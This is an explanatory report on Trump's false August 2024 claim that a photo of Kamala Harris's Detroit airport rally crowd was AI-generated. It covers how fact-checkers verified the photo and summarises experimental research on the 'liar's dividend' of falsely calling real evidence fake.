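# Trump's False Claim That a Photo of Harris's Detroit Rally Crowd Was AI-Generated (August 2024)

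## The rally, the photo and Trump's accusation

On 11 August 2024 Donald Trump, then the Republican US presidential candidate, falsely accused his Democratic opponent, Vice President Kamala Harris, of using artificial intelligence to fake a crowd in a photo. The photo showed supporters greeting Harris's plane at Detroit Metro Airport four days earlier. Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that nobody had been there. In fact, the photo was genuine, and journalists had filmed and photographed the thousands of people who came to the airport.

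Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from patterns it has learned from existing examples. A deepfake is a realistic video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake, which is easier to do because convincing fakes exist. Two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2018), introduced the term in *Deep Fakes*, which they posted online in July 2018 and later published in the *California Law Review*. They argued that as the public learned more about deepfakes, people would be more likely to believe someone who dismissed a real, incriminating recording as one, so teaching people to be wary would also help liars. Within three days of Trump's post, Joffe-Block (2024) used the term to explain his Detroit claim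 in a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

### The rally and its crowd

Harris took over the Democratic ticket in July, after President Joe Biden left the race, and in early August she toured swing states with her new running mate, Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota. On 7 August they held rallies in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, and at an airport hangar in Romulus, a suburb southwest of Detroit. According to the live log of WTOL 11, an Ohio television station, Air Force Two, the vice president's plane, reached the hangar at 6:25 p.m., and Harris and Walz stepped off at 6:32. They spoke from inside the hangar, and CNN (2024) described a crowd that filled the building and spilled onto the tarmac, which had risers, rows of chairs and giant screens for people who could not see the stage.

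The exact size of the crowd is uncertain, though this hardly matters for judging Trump's claim that nobody was there. The Harris campaign said 15,000 people came. Reporters for the Michigan news site MLive arrived at the same figure, according to CBS News' *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit* (2024). Other outlets that printed it, including the local site BridgeDetroit (2024), credited it to the campaign. The public body that oversees the airport gave the Associated Press no number and referred the question to the campaign, according to the AP's report in the Los Angeles Times, *Trump, railing about crowd sizes*. Czopek (2024), in the PolitiFact fact-check *Donald Trump is wrong*, quotes the Detroit Free Press on "several thousand supporters" who lined up hours ahead, but that describes the queue, not the final count. The Detroit News and the television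 channel WDIV reported only that thousands attended. The figure of 15,000 may be right, but it relies heavily on the campaign, which had an interest in a large number.

A campaign staff member took the photo that spread, though news agencies also photographed the scene. Bhavik Lathia, the campaign's mobilization director for battleground states, made it public by posting it on X. VERIFY's *No evidence to support Trump's claim* reproduces his post, which began, "Our MI digital director just texted me this photo," and said that nothing in twenty years of Michigan elections quite compared. Lathia credited the picture to a colleague, Ben Sarle, according to Gattuso (2024) in *Crowd Photos at a Harris-Walz Rally Were Not Generated by AI*. It shows a mass of people, many holding campaign signs or raised phones, facing a large blue and white aircraft.

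### How the rumour reached Trump

Doubts about the crowd appeared online the next day. On 8 August an X user posted a video that zoomed in on supposed irregularities in a rally picture and mocked a Harris supporter for having "resorted to using AI generated images". *Image Of Kamala Harris' August 8, 2024 Detroit Rally* (Payne, 2024), a Lead Stories fact check, reproduces that post. Its screenshots date from the evening of 9 August, so at least one fact-checker was already working on the rumour two days before Trump repeated it. Czopek also found blogs with links to Italy and India that questioned the rally photos on 8 and 9 August.

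At a news conference at his Florida estate on 8 August, reporters asked Trump about the turnout at Harris's rallies, and he replied that nobody had spoken to bigger crowds than he had. He then compared the audience for his speech near the White House on 6 January 2021 with the one that heard Martin Luther King Jr. in Washington in 1963. The National Park Service puts King's audience at about 250,000. The Associated Press had reported at least 10,000 people at Trump's speech, and the congressional committee that investigated that day's attack on the Capitol put the number at about 53,000.

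The rumour took its final shape on Saturday 10 August (the times below are Czopek's, all Eastern). By 12:46 p.m. paying subscribers to X were sharing close-ups of Air Force Two and arguing that its reflections showed an empty tarmac. At 2:47 Chuck Callesto, a conservative commentator who calls himself a social media strategist, announced that the Harris campaign had been "BUSTED using FAKE crowd photo". Jake Shields, a mixed martial arts fighter with 735,000 followers, wrote at 4:46 that Harris was using AI to fake her crowd size. "Check the reflection in the plane," Dinesh D'Souza, a commentator and film-maker who supports Trump, wrote just after 6 p.m. "Does this look like a real picture to you?"

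Gattuso counts D'Souza among the first to suggest that the image was doctored, but he posted hours after Callesto, judging by the timestamps. The Daily Dot's *Trump falls for 'airplane reflection' conspiracy claiming Kamala Harris faked her crowds* says the reflection theory started on TikTok, but gives no times that would show who was first. Callesto's post mattered most because Trump copied it. It had drawn more than 14.4 million views by the evening of 12 August, but that total includes a full day after Trump had shown it to his own followers, so it is a poor measure of how widely the claim had spread without him.

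People who thought the picture fake pointed to several features of it:

- The plane's shiny body and engine seemed to reflect bare ground, with no crowd.
- Some of the hands in the crowd looked distorted.
- The screens of the phones that people were holding up looked dark.
- The aircraft had no visible tail number.

People who claimed the photo was fake most often pointed to the reflection in the plane's engine. Callesto's post showed Lathia's photo beside an enlargement of one of the engines, where it is hard to make out any people reflected in the curved metal. On Sunday 11 August, Trump posted a screenshot of the two images on Truth Social.

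Trump wrote above the screenshot that Harris had "A.I.'d" the picture, that nobody had been waiting at the plane and that the followers shown in the picture "DIDN'T EXIST". He cited the reflection as evidence and added a new claim that an airport maintenance worker had noticed "the fake crowd picture" and turned Harris in. He did not name the worker or give any evidence for the story, which CNN called fabricated. He then extended the accusation to all of Harris's rallies, writing that the "same thing is happening with her fake 'crowds' at her speeches".

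In the same post, Trump also called for Harris's removal from the race, as CNN's transcript confirms: "She should be disqualified because the creation of a fake image is ELECTION INTERFERENCE." The Hill's *Harris campaign fires back at Trump* quotes another passage, which says that Democrats win elections "by CHEATING" and are "even worse at the Ballot Box". A minute later Trump posted another picture of the crowd and wrote, "Look, we caught her with a fake 'crowd.' There was nobody there!"

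The claim also spread on TikTok. *Harris AI crowd size conspiracy theory runs rampant on TikTok* (Little, 2024), published by the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, identified three videos that had drawn large audiences by 13 August. The biggest, with over 3.7 million views, focused on the hands and the dark phones. The other two, with over 3 million and over 1.3 million views, relied on the reflection, and the last repeated Callesto's announcement word for word. Little says Trump's post set off this wave, whereas The Daily Dot reports that the theory began on TikTok. Both may be partly right, since a few videos could have appeared before the post and drawn most of the views after it. After Little's article appeared, TikTok said it was working "aggressively" to remove such material.

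People also offered explanations other than AI for Harris's crowds. CBS News found that a fake Craigslist ad for paid actors at a political event in Phoenix was circulating the same weekend. Fact-checkers had been debunking versions of this hoax since at least 2017. Some Trump supporters attributed the turnout in Wisconsin to the band Bon Iver, which had played there.

### The replies

The Harris campaign replied on X the same day that the picture was "an actual photo of a 15,000-person crowd for Harris-Walz in Michigan". It also replied to one of Trump's Truth Social posts with a video of Air Force Two arriving, captioned "This is what a rally in a swing state looks like." David Plouffe, a senior adviser to Harris, responded to Trump's posts by warning that he "could have the nuclear codes". Lavora Barnes, who chaired the Michigan Democratic Party and had spoken at the rally, jokingly thanked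 whoever made the AI image for including her at the lectern. Joffe-Block notes that the Harris campaign had itself misled people about a crowd that month, though on a much smaller scale, by posting pictures of a Trump rally in Atlanta taken before the seats had filled.

The more established voices on Trump's own side gave him little support. Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, advised him on Fox News on 12 August to "stop questioning the size of her crowds". Fox News also reported, in *Vice President Harris arrives at Detroit-area rally, greeted by thousands*, that unedited video and images from several news agencies contradicted him.

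On 14 August, just after Trump had voted in a primary in West Palm Beach, Florida, a reporter asked him why he had made the claim when video from people at the rally had proved it false. "Well, I can't say what was there, who was there," Trump answered. "I can only tell you about ours." He then said that his crowds were the biggest in the history of politics. Trump no longer claimed to be certain, as he had three days earlier, but he did not say that the crowd had been real or that he had been wrong. HuffPost's *Trump Backtracks When Reporter Confronts Him About Harris Rally AI Lie* (2024) is therefore too generous in treating the reply as an admission.

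Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, said that with these posts Trump was "laying the groundwork for rejecting the election results" if he lost. The Hill's *Sanders accuses Trump of 'laying groundwork for election denial'* quotes his statement of 13 August. Sanders reasoned that supporters who could believe that thousands of people at a televised rally did not exist would not find it hard to believe that the returns from Pennsylvania or Michigan were fraudulent. Sanders was campaigning against Trump and could not know his intentions. But his warning had some basis in the posts, which moved from the photo to the ballot box within a few lines, and Trump had refused to accept his defeat in 2020. Trump won in 2024, so nobody found out whether the claim would have served that purpose.

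### Generated crowds

AI-generated pictures of Harris supporters were also circulating during the argument over the real photo. The best known came from @sarcasmcat24, a self-described parody account on X. On 10 August, after the rumour about the airport photo had begun but before Trump took it up, the account posted a picture of a cheering crowd and wrote that "the Harris/Walz rally last night" had an electricity never seen before. The rally in Romulus had taken place three days earlier, and nothing in the picture tied it to that or any other event. Malashenko (2024), in *Kamala Harris Campaign Did NOT Post AI-Generated Photo Of Crowds*, lists flaws visible on close inspection: a woman with a pointed ear, a man with too many arms, gibberish on clothing, and background faces without bodies.

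Several hours after posting, the account told other users that the picture was AI-generated and that the badly formed faces should have given it away. In *AI image of crowd at Kamala Harris rally was not shared by her campaign*, Furtado (2024) describes further replies in which the creator said the image was made with Photoleap, a photo-editing app, and was meant to mock the Harris campaign.

By then other people were presenting the picture as the campaign's own work, under headlines such as "CAUGHT USING FAKE AI RALLY PHOTOS". Malashenko found the claim in Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese, Russian and Greek. Those who shared the image included the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and the former Republican congressman George Santos. The Journal's *AI-generated pictures used to falsely bolster accusations against Kamala Harris* (2024) reported that the parody post had about 557,900 views,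 far fewer than Callesto's. That count excludes people who saw copies of the picture without the original caption or the later admission.

Some of those copies appeared alongside the real photo. Furtado describes a 20-second TikTok video that opens with the generated crowd, zooms in on its deformed faces, and then cuts to the real airport photo with the reflection on the plane marked in red. On the day of Trump's accusation, a user of an anti-Biden Reddit forum posted a gallery of 15 pictures. Fourteen were AI-generated, with extra limbs and meaningless banners, and the fifteenth was Lathia's photo. The Irish news site The Journal, which examined the gallery with the news agency AFP, found no evidence that the Harris campaign or any prominent Democrat had shared the generated images.

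## How the photo was shown to be genuine

Trump's post claimed that nobody had met Harris at the plane and that her campaign had used AI to make the picture. Evidence of a crowd would not by itself prove the photo genuine, because a campaign could photograph a real crowd and then add people to it. Journalists and forensic experts therefore examined both the event and the image file.

### The same crowd on other cameras

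The photo could be checked against recordings that other people made independently at the rally. Journalists from the Associated Press and other organisations, who had travelled with Harris or were on the tarmac, recorded the crowd as she arrived, according to the AP report published by ABC News as *Trump falsely claims a crowd photo from Harris' campaign rally in Detroit*. An AFP video journalist filmed supporters inside the hangar and out on the tarmac, The Journal reports. Tamara Keith, Joffe-Block's colleague at NPR, took her own pictures there. So did the presenter Sumi Somaskanda, who says in the BBC's *Trump falsely claims Kamala Harris crowd was faked* that the crowd "stretched out onto the airfield".

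Some of the coverage was live, which left almost no time to alter it. PetaPixel's *Trump Wrongly Claims Photos of Harris Rally Crowds Are AI-Generated* (2024) reports that C-SPAN broadcast nearly two hours of the event. *Kamala Harris' August 8, 2024, Detroit Rally Photo Is NOT AI-Generated* (Payne, 2024) reproduces frames from live coverage by the Detroit Free Press and Fox Business, a channel few people would suspect of helping Harris.

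PetaPixel added that AI could not yet produce believable crowds on video. That argument was fair in August 2024 but no longer works. OpenAI's video generator Sora has since set off a surge of fake clips on social media, according to Thompson's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* in The New York Times. The Detroit footage is still good evidence because competing organisations shot it separately, and all of them would have had to invent the same crowd.

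These recordings show that people were at the airport, but they are weaker evidence on whether someone added people to one particular photo. Pictures taken from nearly the same spot are the most useful for checking that. Gattuso found that the Reuters photographer Elizabeth Frantz had captured the crowd from a slightly different position. An AP picture by Carlos Osorio has a similar angle and different lighting, according to Snopes, a fact-checking site quoted in *No, crowd at U.S. Vice President Kamala Harris' rally was not 'fake'* (Širovnik, 2024). The Journal and AFP compared individuals and found that some of the spectators in the disputed photo also appear in other images from the rally. Invented people would be unlikely to appear in a news agency's pictures, though the match covers only some of the crowd.

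VERIFY, a fact-checking team whose work airs on local American television stations, relied mostly on this kind of evidence, though it also searched the photo for distorted faces and scrambled text and found none. It used a reverse image search to trace the photo to Lathia's post, then compared it with AP photos, the Free Press livestream and pictures by people who had attended, including Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who photographed the crowd from an inside corner of the hangar. VERIFY did not have the original file, and cautioned that only the original metadata could confirm with certainty that a photo is real, which overstates what metadata can prove.

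### The original file

The Harris campaign sent what it described as the original photo to several newsrooms. CBS News read the metadata, which is information stored in an image file, and found that the picture was taken on an iPhone 12 Pro Max at 6:28 p.m. on 7 August. The BBC's verification team found the same device and time. According to WTOL 11's log, the plane had arrived at the hangar by then, but Harris and Walz had not yet stepped off.

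CBS News compared the original photo with the version on social media and found that it had been brightened and cropped, but saw no signs of AI manipulation. The campaign also gave the BBC other pictures taken by the same person from the same spot. One of them, from a minute earlier, shows the same crowd in shadow. Brightening made people who were dim in the original easier to see, which explains much of the online version's odd look. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, compared several versions and concluded that the only changes were to brightness or contrast, and perhaps some sharpening. Such edits don't add people to a crowd.

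This check is limited because the file came from the campaign Trump had accused. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that ordinary photo metadata has no protection against tampering and is easy for anyone to edit. A dishonest campaign could have entered a suitable phone and time. Producing a second frame with the same people under different light would have been harder, but not impossible.

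Images from other people's cameras showed that the Detroit photo was genuine without the need for a digital signature, a cryptographic seal that becomes invalid if someone alters the signed information. Neither CBS News nor the BBC reported a signature on the photo. Young and colleagues regard a signature on the original file as the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake, but "only" goes too far for a public event that other people also recorded. A signature would not have ended the argument either. The leading standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition that Microsoft helped to found, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that it "was not designed to determine authenticity". Young and colleagues also accept that a valid signature does not make the content true and that a conventional offline camera cannot sign a picture securely enough for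 high confidence.

### Detection software

Joffe-Block said in an NPR broadcast carried by WFDD that Farid thought the photo "a bit strange looking" when he first saw it. Farid ran it through two AI-image detectors, which are computer models trained to find statistical traces that image generators leave. Both were developed by GetReal Labs, a company he co-founded, and neither found evidence of AI. He posted the result on LinkedIn on 9 or 10 August (fact-checkers give both dates), before Trump made his accusation. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University then analysed the photo for AFP with his own specialised software, which "did not find any evidence that the image was generated by AI", according to AFP's *Trump shares false claim that Harris campaign doctored photo* (2024).

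Fact-checkers also tried AI-detection tools that anyone can use online. Payne got negative results from the University at Buffalo's DeepFake-o-meter and Hive. Širovnik got three more, including one from Sightengine, which gave a 5 percent chance that the photo was AI-generated. A fourth tool Širovnik tried, Is It AI, rated the photo "somewhat likely" to be AI-generated.

A negative result means that the software did not find the traces it knows how to look for. It does not mean that the traces were never there, and Farid and Stamm both worded their findings accordingly, as an absence of evidence. There are several ways for a fake to pass:

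- It may come from a generator that was missing from the detector's training. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes this as a key failing of detection tools.
- Compression may have wiped out the traces. *DailyBench* (2026), which tests detectors on images from recent generators, suggests that saving a picture as a JPEG suppresses the fine detail that many of them rely on.
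- Somebody may have used AI to change part of a real photo, which is harder to catch than a wholly generated one.

*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) measured how much a detector can depend on matching the generator that made an image. Many generators build a picture in compressed form, then use a component called a decoder to turn it into pixels. Repeating the compression and decoding hardly changes the finished picture, but it changes a real photo more. With the exact decoder, a test based on this difference caught 94 to 100 percent of images from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With nearly identical decoders, it caught only 7 to 42 percent. Pandey also trained detectors on the same kind of trace, and their performance fell by 19 to 27 percentage points after a single resize and re-save or a mild blur. These figures do not measure the error of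 Farid's or Stamm's software, which may work quite differently. But before most people saw the Detroit photo, it had been brightened, cropped and compressed by a social media platform, the kind of handling that hides traces.

The problem of partial edits matters here because the plane in the photo was clearly real and Trump claimed that the crowd around it was fake. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five commercial detectors for the company NewsGuard on 15 news photos of the war between the United States and Iran. Sightengine, one of the five, correctly identified all the authentic photos as real, but it caught only five of the 15 after the testers had used AI to change what they showed. Thompson similarly found that most detectors missed AI edits to real images.

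Detectors also mistake authentic photos for AI-generated ones. The five tools in the NewsGuard test did so 13 percent of the time, and the worst did so for six photos out of 15. The head of one of the companies that make them blamed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and several of those apply to the Detroit picture. Širovnik's one positive result is therefore weak evidence too.

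Farid told Czopek that he had "no doubt that the photo is real". His two models alone could not support that much certainty, but he also pointed out that many other photos and videos showed the same basic scene, and that the lettering on the signs and the plane had none of the garbling common in AI images at the time.

### Why the plane reflected no crowd

The empty reflection on Air Force Two persuaded more doubters than anything else. Checking it was reasonable, since Farid's *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) found that images from the generator DALL·E 2 often had implausible reflections. But a reflection is only evidence once someone has worked out what the surface should show, and the viral posts included no such analysis.

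Light leaves a shiny surface at the same angle it arrived at, so someone who looks into a mirror from the left sees what is to the right rather than themselves. Air Force Two was turned slightly relative to the camera, and turning a mirror shifts the reflected line of sight by twice the angle. A turn of 5 degrees, for example, shifts it by 10 degrees, which is almost nine metres sideways at a distance of 50 metres from the plane. Farid told AFP that, with the camera so far away, "even a small rotation" would significantly change what appeared in the reflection.

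The curve of the fuselage matters even more. The fuselage is roughly a cylinder lying on its side, so sky and tarmac fill nearly all of the reflection, and distant objects at about the height of the plane shrink to a thin strip between them. Suppose, for illustration, that the crowd took up 3 degrees from top to bottom when seen from the plane. Tilting a reflective surface by one degree turns the reflection by two, so the crowd would fit into 1.5 degrees of the curve, or about five centimetres on a fuselage four metres wide. Farid's 3D model of the plane, the crowd and the camera gave much the same result, with even a large crowd showing up as "only a tiny sliver", according to FactCheck.org's *Harris Drew a Crowd in Detroit, But Detractors Spread Bogus Claim* (2024).

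The crowd was also further from the plane than it looked. Barricades held people back. The BBC examined a Getty photo taken from the opposite direction, which shows clear tarmac in front of the plane as Harris and Walz walk away from it. Andrew Harnik, who photographed the rally for Getty, says in The Daily Beast's *Trump Rolls Out Bonkers Harris Plane Conspiracy* that the plane was "a pretty far distance from the crowd", and that a zoom lens like his can make the two seem much closer together. Stamm told AFP that, given the viewing angle and the curved hull, the plane and its engine would reflect the ground immediately in front of them.

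The engine close-up that people shared as proof that the campaign's photo was AI-generated came from a different photo. McManagan (2024), in *US candidate Kamala Harris's rally crowd photos not altered with AI*, traced it to a picture by the news agency EPA of Harris and Walz leaving the plane. Other agencies' photos show the same reflection without a visible crowd, and FactCheck.org noticed that the belly of the plane did not reflect the crowd at some of Trump's airport rallies either. A missing crowd reflection is therefore not a sign that a photo was made with AI.

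### Hands, halos and the tail number

The remaining oddities had ordinary causes. Farid told Joffe-Block that the distorted hands came from a low-resolution copy of the photo. When Payne obtained the original from the campaign and enlarged the part that a viral video had mocked, the people in it looked more natural. Farid believed the halos around many heads and bodies came from the unusual lighting in the hangar. Air Force Two has no tail number, which VERIFY describes as a security measure. The BBC found none in other pictures from Detroit or in recent footage of the plane elsewhere.

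VERIFY and Širovnik also took the photo's normal-looking bodies as a sign that it was real. That was reasonable in 2024, when AI-generated crowds often included people with too many arms, but this sign has since become much less reliable. In early 2026, Thompson wrote that it was often impossible to tell real pictures from fake ones.

### How much each check proves

Independent corroboration is the strongest evidence. It refutes Trump's claim that nobody was there and doesn't rely on the campaign, and the photos from similar angles make an invented crowd very hard to believe. The original file is the next strongest, and the best evidence of whether this particular picture was altered before it was posted, but it depends on the campaign having supplied the real file. AI detectors are weaker evidence because they miss some fakes and sometimes flag genuine photos. The explanations of the reflection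 and the hands are the weakest because they only remove reasons for doubt, though they may have been the most persuasive to people who had looked closely at the reflection in the plane's engine.

The best of this evidence exists because the rally was public. Investigators could compare the photo with a live broadcast and a rival photographer's pictures, and check the phone's clock against a television station's log. If Harris had met a dozen donors in a closed room while one aide filmed, investigators would have only a file from an interested party, metadata that anyone can edit and some detector scores, and the aide might be unable to prove that an authentic recording was real.

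## What politicians gain by calling real evidence fake

A politician caught on a genuine recording that is hard to authenticate can apologise, stay silent, deny the story or call the recording a fake. Chesney and Citron predicted in 2018 that calling it a fake would help the politician. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments to test that prediction.

### Two ways a false denial can work

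The first strategy is informational uncertainty, in which the politician says so much is now faked that nobody can know what is true. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying, "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012." He did not have to show that any particular image was false. Voters who want to be accurate but cannot tell whom to believe may suspend judgement, which gives them less reason to punish the politician. Schiff and colleagues expected this strategy to work best on people in the political middle.

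In the second strategy, oppositional rallying, a politician blames opponents or the media for the alleged fake so that supporters will rally behind the politician. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. He also accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. A denial like this gives supporters a reason to disregard bad news about someone they like. Some may believe it, and others may repeat it out of loyalty. The researchers expected the largest effect among members of the politician's own party.

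### Scandals that people read about

Schiff and colleagues showed 15,287 American adults a real scandal, followed in most cases by a response the researchers had written for the politician. According to the study's *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, each scandal was an arguably offensive or embarrassing remark by Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James or Todd Akin, two politicians from each party who were no longer active in politics. The researchers modelled the uncertainty version of the response partly on Dastis, and the rallying version on Fouts and on a Trump tweet that blamed the "Fake News Media" and the Democrats for criticism of his handling of the pandemic.

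| Study | Date | Respondents | Form of the scandal | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| 2 | Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying, uncertainty plus a fact-check |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology, plain denial, uncertainty |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
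| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |

Respondents then said how willing they were to support the politician, defend him, vote for him and donate to him. The researchers combined the four answers into one score and measured changes in that score using standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

When people read about the scandal, falsely calling it misinformation won the politician more support than staying silent. Across Studies 1, 2, 4 and 5, claims that used informational uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and claims that used oppositional rallying raised it by 0.21. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In Study 1, 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false claim. In Study 4, the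 share fell from 58 to about 49 percent.

Most of this movement was towards neutrality. Among independents in Study 5, oppositional rallying cut the share who opposed the politician from 53 to 32 percent, according to the distributions in the *Supporting Material*. The neutral share rose from 31 to 47 percent, while the share in favour rose only from 16 to 20 percent. That shift may be enough for a politician in trouble, even though it won few people over.

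Support also rose among groups the theory had not singled out. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party, where the researchers had thought it might backfire. Creating uncertainty raised support no more among independents than among the politician's own side. The experiments are therefore good evidence that both strategies work on readers, but much weaker evidence that they work for different reasons.

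It is also unclear how much the denials changed what people believed. Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no significant effect on belief in the scandal, but respondents were asked whether "the story about the politician" was true, and some may have taken "the story" to include his denial. In Study 5, they were asked whether the politician "really said" the quoted words. Of those who saw no response, 44 percent agreed, compared with 36 percent after the uncertainty claim and 35 percent after the rallying claim. This question was better, and the result suggests that the denials did create doubt. But it needs to be replicated because the other three studies found no clear effect, and Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply like a politician who stands up to the media.

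Calling real evidence fake did not measurably reduce trust in the press as a whole, compared with staying silent. Trust was already low, with only 23 to 33 percent of people in the groups where the politician stayed silent saying they trusted the media, and each respondent saw only one or two such claims.

### Apologies and plain denials

Silence is a weak response to compare against. In Study 3, the researchers compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and 0.06 more than the plain denial, but the second difference was small enough to be due to chance.

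The liar's dividend is supposed to come from the existence of convincing fakes. But if "I never said it" works about as well as "it's all faked these days", politicians may gain nothing that liars did not already gain decades ago. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people's awareness of fakes may instead have made even plain denials more believable. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, since all the respondents lived in a world that already had deepfakes. It shows that politicians can benefit from lying about a written report, but not that AI has increased the benefit.

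The experiments may also overstate what a politician would gain in practice. People saw the denial moments after the scandal, with no reporters or rivals to answer it, and the remarks at issue were mild for a political scandal. But inattentive respondents probably lowered the estimates. In the four studies that used the survey platform Lucid, only 37 to 44 percent of people passed both attention checks, and the effects were similar or larger among those who did.

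### The fact-check result

One group in Study 2 read the uncertainty claim and then a statement, attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, that the politician had made the comments as reported. Support in this group was 0.012 standard deviations lower than in the group that saw no response, which is practically no difference. De Kleer (2024), in a short summary of the research titled *Cry “Fake News” and Gain Support*, writes that fact-checking can eliminate the gains from the liar's dividend, and Schiff and colleagues say much the same.

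The numbers are less conclusive than that. Without the fact-check, the claim raised support in Study 2 by only 0.077 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.045, so the study did not firmly establish a gain to eliminate. A more useful comparison is between the two groups that read the claim, with and without the fact-check. Their support differed by 0.089 standard deviations, which is about two standard errors if the groups were of similar size. The fact-check probably helped, but this is a single result on the edge of statistical significance, and it concerns text only.

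The test also gave the fact-checkers better conditions than they usually have. Everyone in the group saw the correction right after the lie, and the politician did not reply. The *Supporting Material* warns that real politicians argue back and can drown out fact-checkers, and that people seldom look for corrections themselves. When the researchers offered links about spotting fake news and deepfakes at the end of the survey, fewer than 2 percent of participants clicked.

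### Scandals on video

False claims helped politicians much less when the evidence was a video. Studies 1 and 4 tested both strategies on people who had watched the politician make the remark, and only one of the four tests found a gain, which was 0.14 standard deviations for oppositional rallying in Study 4. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons why rallying might have worked in November 2022 but not in February 2021. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. The later study also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and it recruited people from a different survey platform.

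The wording may partly explain the difference between text and video. People who read about the scandal saw the politician call the story false and misleading, while those who watched it saw him call the video a deepfake. The second claim is bolder because it means someone must have faked the video.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video offered so much protection. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state legislators, a Republican or a Democrat, slurring and pausing. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with the allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement from the politician, either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake, and rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7.

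Both politicians were rated much higher after calling the video a deepfake than after apologizing. The Republican's average rating was 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the Democrat's was 4.07 and 3.01. The claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated. On a scale where 4 meant undecided, the average rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for the Republican's clip, but only from 3.32 to 4.12 for the Democrat's, so that group ended up unsure.

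This result conflicts with the earlier ones less than it seems to, because the study compared the deepfake claim with an apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the allegation, which may have lowered the ratings. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this. The politician was rated 1.22 points higher overall after claiming the video was a deepfake than after apologising, and only 0.20 points of that difference came through the belief that the video was manipulated. Without a group that saw no response, nobody can tell how much of the rest came from a successful lie and how much from a damaging apology.

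The choice of comparison cannot explain the whole difference, however. Schiff and colleagues also compared a false claim with an apology, though for text, and found an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with about one standard deviation in the German study. The offence and the question asked may explain part of this gap. Apparent drunkenness bears directly on whether someone seems competent and reliable, while an offensive remark may be easier to apologise for.

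The participants also differed. Almost 63 percent were students, their average age was 30, and they could not vote for either politician. Grohmann and colleagues chose American legislators because Germans were unlikely to know them. That kept party loyalty out of the experiment, but it also gave participants little to judge by except a short clip and a statement. The effect is too large to dismiss as noise, even in a small sample, but it is unclear whether it would hold for voters who already have firm opinions of a politician.

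Grohmann and colleagues note that respondents in the American studies found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to trust what they have seen before. They also think that public discussion of deepfakes had made viewers more suspicious by 2024. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues similarly suggest that growing awareness may make false deepfake claims more effective. This is plausible, but neither team tested it by repeating the same experiment as awareness grew.

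### A denial that people rejected

Such a claim can meet widespread public distrust, as one did in Sudan. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that an authentic leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated. He used both strategies, blaming opponents and saying that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4 percent expressed distrust and 1.9 percent (two replies) expressed trust.

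Many who rejected the claim thought the conversation's overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang were too complex for AI to have produced. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation. The first argument weakens as voice generators improve, and the second depends on who is speaking.

These replies are poor evidence of what the public thought. People who reply to politicians are often critics, and sorting by likes favours opinions that are already popular. Mohamed also had no comparison group, so Ardol may have gained something among people who read his statement but didn't reply. Still, the case is a useful corrective to experiments in which participants see a denial on its own and know little about the person making it.

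### Deniability as a probability

The experiments measure how people respond to a false denial. A separate question is how much doubt a recording deserves. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat it as a problem in probability. Suppose that someone runs a recording through an AI detector, and that the detector does not flag it. Three numbers then matter:

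- g is the share of such recordings that the viewer believes to be genuine.
- s is the detector's hit rate, the share of fakes that it flags.
- f is its false alarm rate, the share of genuine recordings that it flags by mistake.

If no recordings carry digital signatures, Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(genuine | passes) = g(1 − f) / [g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − s)]

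Deniability is one minus this figure, or the chance that a recording which passed the detector is nevertheless fake.

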